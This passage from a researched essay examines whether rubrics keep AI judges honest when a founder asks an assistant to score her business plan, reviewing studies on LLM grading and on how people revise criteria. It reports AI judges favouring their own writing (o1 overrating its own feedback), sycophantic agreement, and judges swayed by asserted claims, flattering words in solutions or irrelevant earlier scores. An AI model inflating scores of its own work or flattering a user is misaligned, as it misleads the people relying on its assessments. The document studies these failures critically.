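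| Method | School essays | English learners' essays | Summaries | Descriptions of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric in the prompt, one overall score | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| The same, adjusted to human scores | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| RULERS | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| RULERS without the locked checklist | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| RULERS without quoted evidence | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
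| RULERS without matching the human distribution | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

On both sets of essays, scores from RULERS agreed with human markers' scores far better than scores from a rubric in a prompt did. Adjusting the prompt-based scores closed only about a third of the gap. The gains on the other texts were smaller, and with two Llama models as judges, a simpler checklist method did better than RULERS on the summaries. All the judges in these tests are much older than today's leading models.

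Removing any one part lowered agreement on all four sets of texts. The average loss was 0.04 without the locked checklist, 0.03 without quoted evidence and 0.06 without matching the human distribution. Ten of the twelve losses are less than twice the standard error that Hong and colleagues report for the reduced version, so the ranking of the parts is uncertain. The consistent losses are still some reassurance that each part helps.

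The founder can't copy the part with the largest average effect, because she doesn't have 200 business plans with trustworthy scores. Even the version without distribution matching kept its regression on human scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well a locked checklist works without them. She can still lock her criteria and demand quotations, but neither step improves a bad rubric. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a vague rubric may stay vague after their system turns it into a checklist.

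### Scores that depend on the rest of the list

The founder's formula treats demand, clarity and novelty as separate, but an assistant that scores them all in one reply may not score them independently. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a model's verdict on a criterion given alone with its verdict on the same criterion given as part of the whole list. The text under review stayed the same, so the two verdicts should have matched.

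One of the three datasets had three criteria per text, like the founder's plan, each scored from 1 to 5. On it, the model Qwen3-32B gave the same score both ways 70% of the time, and all three scores matched for only 41% of texts. The models repeated at least 98% of their verdicts when the researchers reran the same prompt with a different random seed, so random variation was not the cause. Longer lists produced larger shifts. On a set of science questions scored from 0 to 4, the average shift grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Changing the order of the criteria also changed some verdicts.

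In one example, a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, scored an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics. It gave the answer 3 for comprehension and 3 for factual support when it considered each criterion alone, but 4 and 2 when it scored all the criteria together. Its comments also changed, from describing the idea as accurate but lacking a citation to describing the answer as offering no factual evidence at all.

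Equal and opposite errors don't cancel out when the weights differ. If the assistant scores demand a point too high and clarity a point too low, the founder's total rises by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. She can avoid most of this by having each criterion scored in a separate conversation. The same work also trained a model to keep criteria apart, with some success, but users of a commercial assistant can't do that.

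Scoring criteria separately gives steadier results than scoring them jointly, but not clearly more accurate ones. When the researchers compared each model's verdicts with GPT-4.1's on a set of medical conversations, separate scoring gave slightly better agreement for the two larger models and slightly worse agreement for the two smaller ones. The researchers acknowledge that seeing related criteria together may sometimes help a judge.

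### When the assistant helped write the plan

Many founders probably ask an assistant to draft or polish the plan before asking it for a score. Chen and colleagues tested whether a model marks its own writing fairly under a shared rubric. They collected 90 students' explanations of short programs. OpenAI's o1 wrote feedback on all of them, and nine teaching assistants each wrote feedback on 30. Three of the researchers scored all 360 messages from 0 to 2 on each of five criteria, without knowing who wrote them. o1 then scored the same messages with the same rubric.

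o1 scored its own feedback higher than the researchers did, and the teaching assistants' feedback lower. The researchers did rate o1's feedback highly, giving its messages an average of 8.50 out of 10, and only two of the nine teaching assistants did better. But o1 overrated how well it had credited what students got right, pointed out errors and avoided giving away the answer. The researchers had practised using the rubric together, and o1 had not. This may explain why they agreed with one another more than with o1, but it doesn't obviously explain why o1's errors favoured its own work.

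Lin looked for the same bias and found no sign of it, perhaps partly because the models in that study were newer. They also had official answers for most questions, whereas the quality of feedback is a matter of judgement. If the official answers made the difference, Lin's result should not reassure the founder. She would be prudent to have a different company's model score a plan that her usual assistant helped write, although Chen and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's preference for machine-written text can extend to other models' output.

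### Criteria that reward agreement

A rubric can make flattery worse if one of its criteria rewards agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied this in training, where a judge's scores shape how a model behaves. They searched a list of 3,602 values for ones likely to make a judge prefer sycophantic replies and chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. For each value, they had Claude Opus write one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. Their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric emphasising social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

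The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each rubric and gave every copy the same test messages. The rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% for copies trained on rubrics that emphasised the values and 36.93% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. It was 37.89% for a copy trained with a neutral judge. The gap between paired rubrics was widest for supportiveness, at 5.98 percentage points.

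These effects are small, and the researchers picked the values because they expected them to cause problems. When they chose 20 values at random, some rubrics raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. The experiment also concerns what a model learns over a thousand training steps, while the founder only wants a score for one document. Still, she can use the wording of those rubrics to see what to look for in her own. If she adds "stays true to my vision" as a criterion with a weight of 0.3, an assistant can add three points to the total just by agreeing with her.

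### Consistency is not resistance to flattery

Most of this evidence concerns consistency. Let s(x, R, u) be the score for a text x under rubric R when the user adds the message u. Hong and colleagues reworded and reordered their rubrics and found that the agreement of RULERS with human markers stayed fairly stable. Roughly speaking, they were testing whether

s(x, R, u) ≈ s(x, R′, u)

where R′ expresses the same standard in different words. The founder needs to know whether

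s(x, R, u) ≈ s(x, R, u′)

where u says nothing about her and u′ says that she wrote the plan, gave up her job for it and hopes it is ready. A judge could pass the first test and fail the second. If it added two points whenever a user claimed to be the author, rewording the rubric wouldn't reveal this. A judge that gives almost everything the same high mark would also look very stable, and Lin's judges came close to that on questions whose source had published no marking criteria.

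The experiments on stated liking and authorship did not use a detailed rubric, and no published study appears to have combined a rubric with claimed authorship, stated hopes or complaints about a low score. People who recommend rubrics as protection against flattery are therefore inferring that, because rubrics make scoring more consistent, they also make it resistant to pressure from the user.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested one kind of pressure on judges that had a rubric. They had eight models score 20 texts of fair to good quality from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also identified the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and an earlier score below 4. The researchers picked the earlier score at random, so it carried no information about the text.

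Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw these details. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. Telling the judge to ignore the extra details didn't reduce the effect in the case tested. The prompt added several details at once, so the score alone may not account for the whole drop. Still, using a rubric did not prevent irrelevant information from influencing these judges.

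The researchers tested only low earlier scores, so the founder can't conclude that mentioning a friend's 9 would push her own score up. But if she revises the plan and asks again in the same conversation, the old score will still be there and may hold the new one down.

Other experiments suggest which remarks are risky. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that inspect the work of AI agents and found that asserting something swayed them far more than asking them to check it. Statements credited to an expert in the field had the most influence. On four of five datasets, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success. By that evidence, telling a judge "my mentor says this is ready" is riskier than asking it "please check whether this is ready", and telling it that an investor hated the plan may be riskier still.

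Asking an assistant to be lenient can lower its standards. In *SLMJury* (2026), an instruction to give partial credit and overlook minor errors cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy as a judge by about 10%, because the model began to accept wrong solutions whose reasoning looked plausible. The best judges hardly changed. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that flattering words inside a wrong maths solution could also raise its score slightly.

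An assistant may know things about the founder that she hasn't mentioned in the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 6.97 percentage points on average and by as much as 21.4 points in GPT-4o mini. They didn't give the models a scoring rubric, so it is unknown how much of this effect a rubric would remove. Until someone tests this, the founder has reason to turn off the assistant's memory before asking for scores.

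The only evidence on pushback comes from classroom records. *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025) reports 185 appeals in a course that used language models for grading, of which 137 led to a new grade. Some students had received no credit for partly correct answers, so many of these changes were probably right. Nobody submitted groundless appeals to see how many would succeed, which the founder would need to know before arguing with a score of 3.

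### Writing "demand" so that it can be checked

The founder can't control how a model responds to her hopes, but she can limit how many scores would be defensible. The table compares vague levels for demand with a more exact version of her deposit-based ones.

| Score | Vague version | Checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Potential customers show some interest | She has interviewed at least 15 potential customers, but fewer than 30 strangers have left a deposit |
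| 6 | Potential customers show promising interest | At least 30 strangers have each left a $20 deposit |
| 9 | Potential customers show strong interest | At least 100 subscribers have paid for three months in a row |

Suppose her plan reports that she interviewed twenty people. Most found the idea interesting and several asked to hear from her at launch, but nobody has paid. Under the vague version, an assistant could give 6 and quote the people who asked to hear from her. The quotation would be genuine, and nobody could show that their interest wasn't promising. A 6 would be just enough for the plan to pass. Under the checkable version, a 6 requires thirty deposits. The plan reports none, so demand stays at 3 and the plan fails.

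She should also tell the assistant to use only the scores she has described. Otherwise it could give the interviews a 5 for being better than a bare 3, which would add a full point to the total without contradicting anything she wrote. Models seem to follow this kind of instruction well. In Lin's main experiment, only one of 3,456 grades fell outside the levels the rubric allowed.

A criterion can be easy to check and still measure the wrong thing. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes an automated check for excessive praise in educational software, which originally looked for three or more praise phrases close together. It flagged warm replies that praised specific strengths and also corrected mistakes, so the developers rewrote it. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists similar faults, such as criteria that a writer can meet by including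 a keyword, adding a heading or reaching a certain length. If the founder's rubric gave 6 to a plan that "discusses at least twenty interviews", her plan could score 6 even if everyone she interviewed said no.

She can look for such faults by imagining the easiest way to earn each score. She could get thirty deposits from friends with little effort, so the criterion requires strangers. Thirty refundable deposits of one dollar would be weak evidence that people would pay for a subscription, so it also specifies an amount. She could ask an assistant to look for other loopholes, and *iRULER* (2026) found that people wrote better rubrics when an AI tool explained its feedback on their drafts. But she should ask before the assistant has seen the plan, or its suggestions may favour the plan's strengths.

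The assistant can't help much with a demand score of this kind, because it can't see the founder's bank account. She or a friend can score demand and leave clarity and novelty to the assistant. Those two scores are harder to check against any record, so they are easier to inflate, but inflating them can't get the plan past her pass mark while demand stays at 3.

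## Changing criteria after the feedback: learning or giving way

Locking a rubric also locks in whatever the founder didn't know when she wrote it. People often discover what they value only by judging examples, so the criteria she wrote in advance may not be worth keeping. This objection is more serious than doubts about her willpower because it applies even if she keeps her commitment.

### Criteria drift

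Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) for changes in people's criteria as they judge. In their study, nine people who build software with language models, including engineers, startup executives and consultants, used a tool called EvalGen to write automatic checks on a model's output. The researchers supplied the task, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Participants thought aloud and had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of checks they liked. EvalGen suggested criteria, asked participants to mark sample outputs as good or bad, and chose the checks that agreed best with those marks.

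The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade some outputs to find out what their criteria were. Seven started with criteria and two started by grading. One of the seven said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. But grading first didn't produce final criteria either, because people kept refining them as they graded more outputs, and some changed earlier grades.

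Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants had required every name the model extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this of only most names. Another had to decide whether the model could take "Nike" from the hashtag #Nike if it dropped the symbol. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

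A change is easy to see when the founder adds a criterion, because the new one has to take its weight from the others, but if she reinterprets a criterion, her list may look the same. In the proper-noun example, the two participants may have realised that their first rule was stricter than the task required, or they may have relaxed it because the model kept failing it. The study had no independent measure of whether the later criteria were better, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

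Refusing to change criteria can cause problems too. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade without thinking it was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle criteria completely before judging outputs, and they doubt that more time would have helped. They compare the process to teachers updating a marking scheme as common errors emerge, and to courts repeatedly facing cases that the existing standard doesn't cover. But a study of nine people working for less than an hour can't establish that complete criteria are impossible. The participants were also new to the task, whereas the founder may have thought about her business for months.

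There is some evidence that looking at examples produces better lists of criteria. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), a system broadened human-written rubrics by comparing pairs of outputs and drawing new criteria from them, often about evidence and practical feasibility. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, warns that when criteria keep changing, a better result may reflect a different standard rather than better work. If the founder's plan scores 5.5 in March and 7 under a new rubric in April, she can't tell from those two numbers whether it improved.

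### Correcting a mistake or copying the example

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) separates the criteria people write before seeing outputs from those they write afterwards. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had used a dietitian's or tutor's services. For each of three requests for help, participants spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer, then about fifteen minutes reading three AI-written answers and revising their criteria.

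Some of the new criteria corrected mistakes. One dietitian added a rule against recommending the paleo diet or carb cycling after an answer about weight loss had recommended them. She may well have disapproved of both diets all along, but she only wrote that down because of the bad answer.

Other criteria described what the answers on the screen already did. One answer began by saying that a breakfast cereal was a poor choice, and a dietitian then added a criterion that answers should say right away whether a product is ideal. None of the ten experts had written a criterion about visual formatting before reading any answers. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 such criteria and the teachers 1.8.

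Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is real criteria drift and how much resembles overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. A criterion copied from an example can still be good, since people may not realise that headings help until they see an answer with headings. But the founder has particular reason to distrust copied criteria. If the assistant praises her plan's "compelling brand story" and she then adds brand story to her list, her new standard comes from a compliment. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any output and come back later to look for errors and omissions, and the founder could do the same.

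The people in both studies were judging AI output. They weren't being praised for their own work, and they had little reason to want any particular output to pass. The studies therefore show that people's criteria change when they look at examples, but not how flattery affects those criteria.

### Stable weights and unstable scores

People can score the same work differently on different occasions. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate seven research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh was a control taken from a recent paper by other scientists in the participant's field. The control was the same both times, though participants didn't know it would reappear.

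The control idea's average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Despite the paper's title, this is weak evidence that the scientists became more lenient, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01 and so includes no change at all. The evidence that individuals were inconsistent is much stronger. The correlation-like measure of agreement between a person's two ratings was only 0.586, where 1 would mean identical ratings. From the typical error in a single rating, 1.585 points, the researchers calculated how far one person's rating must move before it probably reflects a real change of view:

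1.96 × √2 × 1.585 ≈ 4.4 points

The founder's plan needs only 1.5 more points to pass. If she rated it by overall impression and then rated it again three weeks later, ordinary inconsistency could easily raise the score that much. A rubric with checkable levels should make her scores steadier, but the study didn't test one.

The weights seemed to change less. Zhang and colleagues inferred them from how each participant's scores on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, predicted the overall rating, and found no significant change between the two occasions. This is a problem for the defence, because the founder's written standard fixes the weights but still allows the scores to change.

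The experiment also shows how to use a control. Between the two rounds, the researchers tuned their AI system to the first set of ratings. The ideas it then selected scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but after the researchers subtracted each person's change on the control idea, the difference was about −0.16, indistinguishable from zero. The founder could likewise keep an old plan unchanged and score it again whenever she scores a new draft. The scientists weren't receiving praise, so their ratings show how much judgement varies without it.

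### What is known about flattery and standards

No published study appears to have recorded people's criteria before and after flattering feedback on their own work.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) comes closest to measuring how people's weights change. Over three rounds, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas and completed a questionnaire about which values mattered most to them. In the second round, some chatted for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while others read a fixed list of AI-written considerations. The researchers told the chatbots to help participants think without recommending anything.

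People who chatted gave more priority to personal values over social ones than the readers did. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, and came mainly from self-enhancement values. It had almost vanished by the next round, when participants considered a new dilemma without AI. What people thought of the chatbot did not predict how far their priorities moved.

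This suggests that a short conversation can change the weight people give to different considerations, even when the assistant neither flatters them nor argues for a conclusion. The effect faded quickly, which somewhat supports the idea that the founder should wait until morning before changing a weight. But Rahman and colleagues' participants had moved on to a different problem, while she would be returning to the same plan.

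Persuasion can also work without new evidence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 26.7% of participants reconsidered their rankings after talking to an AI that used a set sequence of persuasive techniques. Framing the criteria was one of several techniques, so the figure doesn't show how many people changed their standards. Personalising the AI's replies made it more influential without changing how participants evaluated it.

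People's explanations of why they changed their minds are hard to interpret. In *ConvScale* (2026), participants rated themselves, did an interview with an AI and then saw the scores it had derived. Three of those who adopted the AI's scores said their own ratings didn't match the concrete examples they had given in the interview. Four others said they had underestimated themselves and the AI had drawn attention to skills they had played down. These four may have been right, but someone who had simply believed flattery would probably say the same.

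Feeling convinced isn't a reliable sign of learning. In Naveed and Fain's policy discussions, people changed their opinion ratings about 37% of the time, with no detectable difference between the accuracy-first assistant and the strongly sycophantic one. Their confidence also rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The founder therefore needs a way to judge a revision that doesn't depend on feeling convinced.

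### When a model reviews its own rubric

She might ask the assistant to check her criteria for gaps. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested what happens when models do this repeatedly. Their main experiment used reports on security weaknesses that the researchers had planted in invented companies' cloud systems, so they knew which reports were correct. An LLM judge answered a list of yes-or-no questions, called checks, about each report, and a report passed only if every answer was yes. Claude models then revised the lists over four rounds, with instructions to look for ambiguities, gaps and flaws that no check would catch.

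One set of lists, which the researchers wrote by hand, initially passed 97.2% of correct reports. After Claude Opus 5.5 revised it four times, it passed 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. The model had added requirements that were never part of the task, especially that reports should recommend how to fix each weakness. Small mistakes add up when a report must pass every check. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct reports, and their mistakes are independent, only about 60% of correct reports will pass all ten.

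Another set became too lenient. A model had improved it by studying 36 reports with their correct verdicts, and had added a question about whether a report mentioned every other real weakness. In later rounds of self-review, Opus removed this question for nearly every company, at one point calling it vague. Among reports that left out a weakness the original checks hadn't anticipated, the share the judge caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8.3% in the other.

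In both cases the rubric moved toward the model's own standard for a good report. This wasn't sycophancy, since there was no user to please, and one rubric became much harsher. But a founder who asks an assistant to tidy up her criteria may get back the assistant's standard instead of her own.

She can't solve this by asking the assistant to invent test cases. Asgari and colleagues tried having the model write sample reports, decide which should pass and revise the rubric whenever the judge disagreed. The judge agreed with the model on at least 71 of 72 samples each time, yet the rubric passed only 5.6% of the correct reports, because the samples reflected the same mistaken standard as the rubric. A single revision using the 36 reports with correct verdicts raised that figure to more than 80%.

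### Deciding which edits to keep

Asgari and colleagues therefore treated each edit as a proposal that had to pass an acceptance test. One of their tests needs to know how much each check contributes, which they measured with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who produced it. If k checks fail the same report, each gets a share of

1/k

If k checks fail a report, each gets an equal share of the responsibility for that verdict. This is because, if someone added the checks to the list in random order, the verdict would change to "fail" at the first of those k, and each is equally likely to come first. A check's share counts in its favour if the report is flawed and against it if the report is correct. A check has a unique catch if it is the only one that fails a flawed report, and deleting it would let that report through.

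During self-review in the security experiment, models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught something no other check did and only two had any blame, so the models were often removing necessary checks. The researchers compared four ways of deciding which edits to accept.

| Acceptance test | What it accepts | Result in the security experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | A whole revision, if verdicts on reports with known answers get hardly any worse | Accepted one revision that cut the correct reports passed from 95.8% to 70.8% in cases outside the test set |
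| Provenance | Edits that leave alone any check from a person or from known verdicts, and new checks that don't fail more than half of all reports | Protected the check for unexpected omissions, but let in some new checks that wrongly failed correct reports |
| Shapley | Deletions that lose no unique catch, additions with no blame, and rewrites that do neither kind of harm | Kept out most excessive requirements, but allowed models to delete the check for unexpected omissions |
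| Shapley and provenance together | Edits that satisfy both tests | Kept nine of ten revision sequences within five points of their starting quality |

The Shapley test missed the value of the omissions check because only one report per company showed that value, and the researchers held back that report when deciding whether to keep the check. A check can look useless just because the available examples never call for it. The founder would make the same mistake if she deleted a criterion about legal liability because none of her old plans ran into trouble.

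The combined test mostly prevented damage. On a set of conversation summaries with human verdicts, it recovered only about half of what unrestricted self-review had lost. All the judges and revising models were versions of Claude, and the samples were small, though the largest effects were too big for that to matter much. Revision could also help, as in one sequence on a different dataset, where the Shapley test alone accepted edits that raised the share of faithful answers passed from 71.4% to 85.7% and slightly increased the number of unfaithful ones caught. Asgari and colleagues also cite a finding that rubric edits that pass standard validation can shift a judge's preferences by up to 27.9%.

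Good performance on sample answers isn't enough to justify changing a criterion. When *From Structure to Validity* (2026) selected revised criteria only by how they behaved on sample answers, 17.84% of those selected didn't fit the task's requirements. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses a model to review proposed changes after a judge has graded the same answer under the old and new criteria. It instructs the reviewer that a changed verdict doesn't prove that a change works. The reviewer must check that the new verdict follows from a justified change, and reject restrictions that the task doesn't support.

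### Three questions to ask about a change

The founder has no collection of plans with known correct verdicts, so she can't calculate credit and blame. She can still ask three questions that follow the same logic. No experiment has tested how well these questions separate sound revisions from unsound ones.

**Does the change cite a fact about the work?** The fact can be about the plan or the business it describes, but she should be able to check it, and it should bear on the criterion she wants to change. A flattering assistant can supply such facts. On problems with a correct answer, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people with opposite leanings converged more when the assistant mentioned a number close to that answer. But an assistant can choose true facts that all favour one side, so an accurate fact alone doesn't justify a revision.

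**Would she have made the change after harsh feedback?** If the reason concerns the business, it should be just as good when it comes with criticism. She can test this by opening a new conversation, telling the assistant she dislikes the plan, and seeing whether she still finds the reason convincing. If she raises the weight on novelty only because an assistant called her plan derivative, she may be giving way to criticism just as she might have given way to praise.

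**Does the change hold when she scores earlier work again?** She applies the new criteria to plans she has already judged and asks whether she would stand by the results. Some verdicts may rightly change, as when a teacher improves a marking scheme and regrades the first essays. She should keep any old scores that the revision doesn't affect, because the inconsistency that Zhang and colleagues found could otherwise hide the effect of the new criteria.

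### Two revisions of the founder's criteria

The founder's plan scores 5.5 under her original criteria and needs 7. Suppose the assistant praises it and also asks who else needs sharp knives every week. She contacts some restaurants, and three with no connection to her each pay $300 in advance. Her rubric gives 6 for demand only if thirty strangers have each left a $20 deposit, so her demand score stays at 3.

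She considers changing the rubric so that a plan also gets 6 for demand if businesses run by strangers have paid at least $600 in advance. The $600 equals thirty deposits of $20, so she hasn't picked it to suit the restaurants' $900. With a 6 for demand, the plan scores 7.0 overall and passes.

In another version of the conversation, with no mention of restaurants, the assistant tells her that originality sets great companies apart and names three that succeeded with ideas nobody had tried. She cuts the weight of demand to 0.2, leaving 0.3 for clarity and 0.5 for novelty, and the plan again scores 7.0.

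The totals are identical, and both changes followed praise, but the first two questions have different answers for each change. The payments are a fact about her business that a friend could confirm from her bank statement, and they would be just as real if the assistant had called the plan hopeless. The three famous companies are no evidence that people will pay to have knives sharpened. If the assistant had called her idea unoriginal, she probably wouldn't have decided that novelty should count for half.

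To answer the third question, she needs other plans. One is the competitor's, which scored 9 for demand, 8 for clarity and 3 for novelty. The other is her own plan from last year to hire out pasta machines by post. She dropped it because people liked the idea in interviews but nobody would pay. It scores 3 for demand, 7 for clarity and 9 for novelty.

| Plan | Original criteria | Prepayments count toward demand | Novelty counts for half |
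|---|---|---|---|
| Knife sharpening | 5.5, fails | 7.0, passes | 7.0, passes |
| Competitor | 7.0, passes | 7.0, passes | 5.7, fails |
| Pasta machines | 5.6, fails | 5.6, fails | 7.2, passes |

The prepayment rule doesn't change either of her earlier verdicts, but the new weights reverse both. With those weights, she would reject a business with loyal customers and approve one that she abandoned because it lacked them. Unless she now believes she was wrong about both, she should restore the original weights.

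The prepayment rule is reasonable enough to consider, but open to dispute. Her original threshold required thirty separate people, perhaps for good reason, since losing one restaurant would mean losing a third of her customers. She could require prepayments from at least ten businesses, but the plan would still fail for now. Whatever she decides, she should write the reason beside the old wording. Many researchers failed to do this when they departed from their preregistered plans.

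## Simpler defences and how they compare

Weighting criteria and describing what earns each score could easily take the founder an hour. It would be much quicker to note her own opinion of the plan before reading the assistant's, phrase her request as a question, tell the assistant to be critical, or hide the fact that the plan is hers. Researchers have tested all of these with AI systems, so the evidence for them is more direct than for written criteria. But these steps mainly protect the scores, and she could still talk herself into different weights or a lower pass mark.

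### Recording a verdict first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think for themselves before they can accept an AI's advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve a similar purpose. In *To Trust or to Think*, an influential early experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In some conditions its suggestion appeared immediately. In the forcing conditions, participants saw the suggestion only after answering alone, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

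| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. This result combines three designs, which did not differ detectably from one another, so it doesn't show how much answering first achieves by itself.

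Forcing made almost no difference over all the questions. Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the averages imply that people got about 72% of answers right when they saw good advice immediately, and about 67% when they saw it after a forcing step. They apparently became warier of good advice as well as bad. If r is the share of advice that is wrong, forcing raises accuracy when

19r > 5(1 − r)

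which means when r is above about 0.21. This is a rough calculation from one experiment, but it shows why the value of thinking first depends on how often the adviser is wrong.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they did best against wrong advice in the conditions they liked and trusted least. Naveed and Fain's participants also gave their lowest ratings to the most accurate assistant. The benefits were also uneven when Buçinca and colleagues split participants by how much they enjoy demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it more. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could easily be chance. But both groups got much better at naming the ingredient.

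This AI had no information about the people it advised, so its mistakes were unrelated to what they hoped to hear. A flattering assistant errs towards what the user wants to hear. If the founder already thinks her plan is ready, writing that down won't protect her from an assistant that agrees.

### Questions about an AI's draft

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer pieces of work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, an AI had produced a list of steps and a draft based on it, and three of the five lists contained a planted error. Participants rated how ready the work was. Some then answered questions about what the AI had assumed in choosing a step, some about what would happen if an important step failed, and some about both. A control group answered neither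 kind. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it.

Participants gave their first rating after seeing the AI's work, so the experiment tests how people reconsider a judgement, not the effect of recording one in advance. Its results are also hard to interpret. People who answered the questions about assumptions accepted faulty work least often and people who answered the what-if questions accepted it most often, but neither group differed reliably from the control group.

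The assumptions group also gave the most accurate feedback in the raw figures. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, that group's odds of giving accurate feedback were 0.45 times those of the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively, but they base this on a comparison with the what-if questions, which may have been worse than asking no questions.

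The questions didn't detectably increase the overall effort people reported. Participants found the combined set more mentally demanding but also more helpful than the assumptions questions alone, though it didn't produce detectably better feedback. In separate interviews, six of twelve people preferred the assumptions questions, four preferred the what-if questions, and one preferred to review the work without any questions.

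It isn't clear who benefited from the questions. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were less likely to change their readiness rating and gave less accurate feedback, the opposite of what one might expect. But these were patterns across all four groups, so they don't show whom the questions helped.

The readiness scale ran from "not ready at all" to "completely ready", and participants may have had different ideas of what "ready" meant. Someone who changed a rating might have spotted an error or changed their standard for "ready".

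### How a verdict differs from criteria

People who record a verdict first may stick to it even when it is wrong. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Some saw an AI's assessment together with the image, while others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who recorded one agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their diagnosis when it differed from the AI's. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They took no longer, but found the AI less useful.

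The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its assessment immediately did only slightly better than those who recorded a diagnosis first, because they also accepted its mistakes. Recording a diagnosis first therefore protected people from bad advice partly by making them ignore advice in general.

People who are sure of their first answer may be especially unlikely to switch to the AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which 27 people had given a different answer from the AI's. For each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds of adopting the AI's answer were 42% lower, so a 50% chance of switching would fall to about 37%. The analysis controlled for who was right, so better first answers don't explain the pattern, but it was exploratory and the sample was small.

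Unlike a verdict recorded in advance, written criteria commit the founder to a method of judging her plan. Suppose she likes the plan and writes "7, ready" before opening the conversation. If the assistant then calls it excellent, her note gives her no reason to doubt either opinion. If she had instead written criteria that gave demand half the weight, and scored her lukewarm interviews honestly, she would have arrived at 5.5 despite liking the plan.

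Criteria also make it easier to accept good news. If thirty strangers leave deposits, the demand score rises under the rubric she already has, whereas if she had written "not ready" instead, she would have to reverse her own verdict.

Ebersole's anagram experiment seems to show the opposite, since people who predicted their performance in advance revised their beliefs more. One difference is that those participants were responding to a measured result, and the radiologists to another opinion, which they could dismiss. A founder who has recorded a verdict may therefore revise it more readily when the assistant's reply contains a fact they can check.

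A verdict is more useful if she scores each criterion separately, because an inflated score for demand would then stand out. She should keep her scores from the assistant so that it can't just agree with them.

Thinking first also takes time that people may not have. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read conflicting documents about a civic problem, make a decision and justify it in an essay. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot was available for the first third of that time, for the last third, throughout or not at all.

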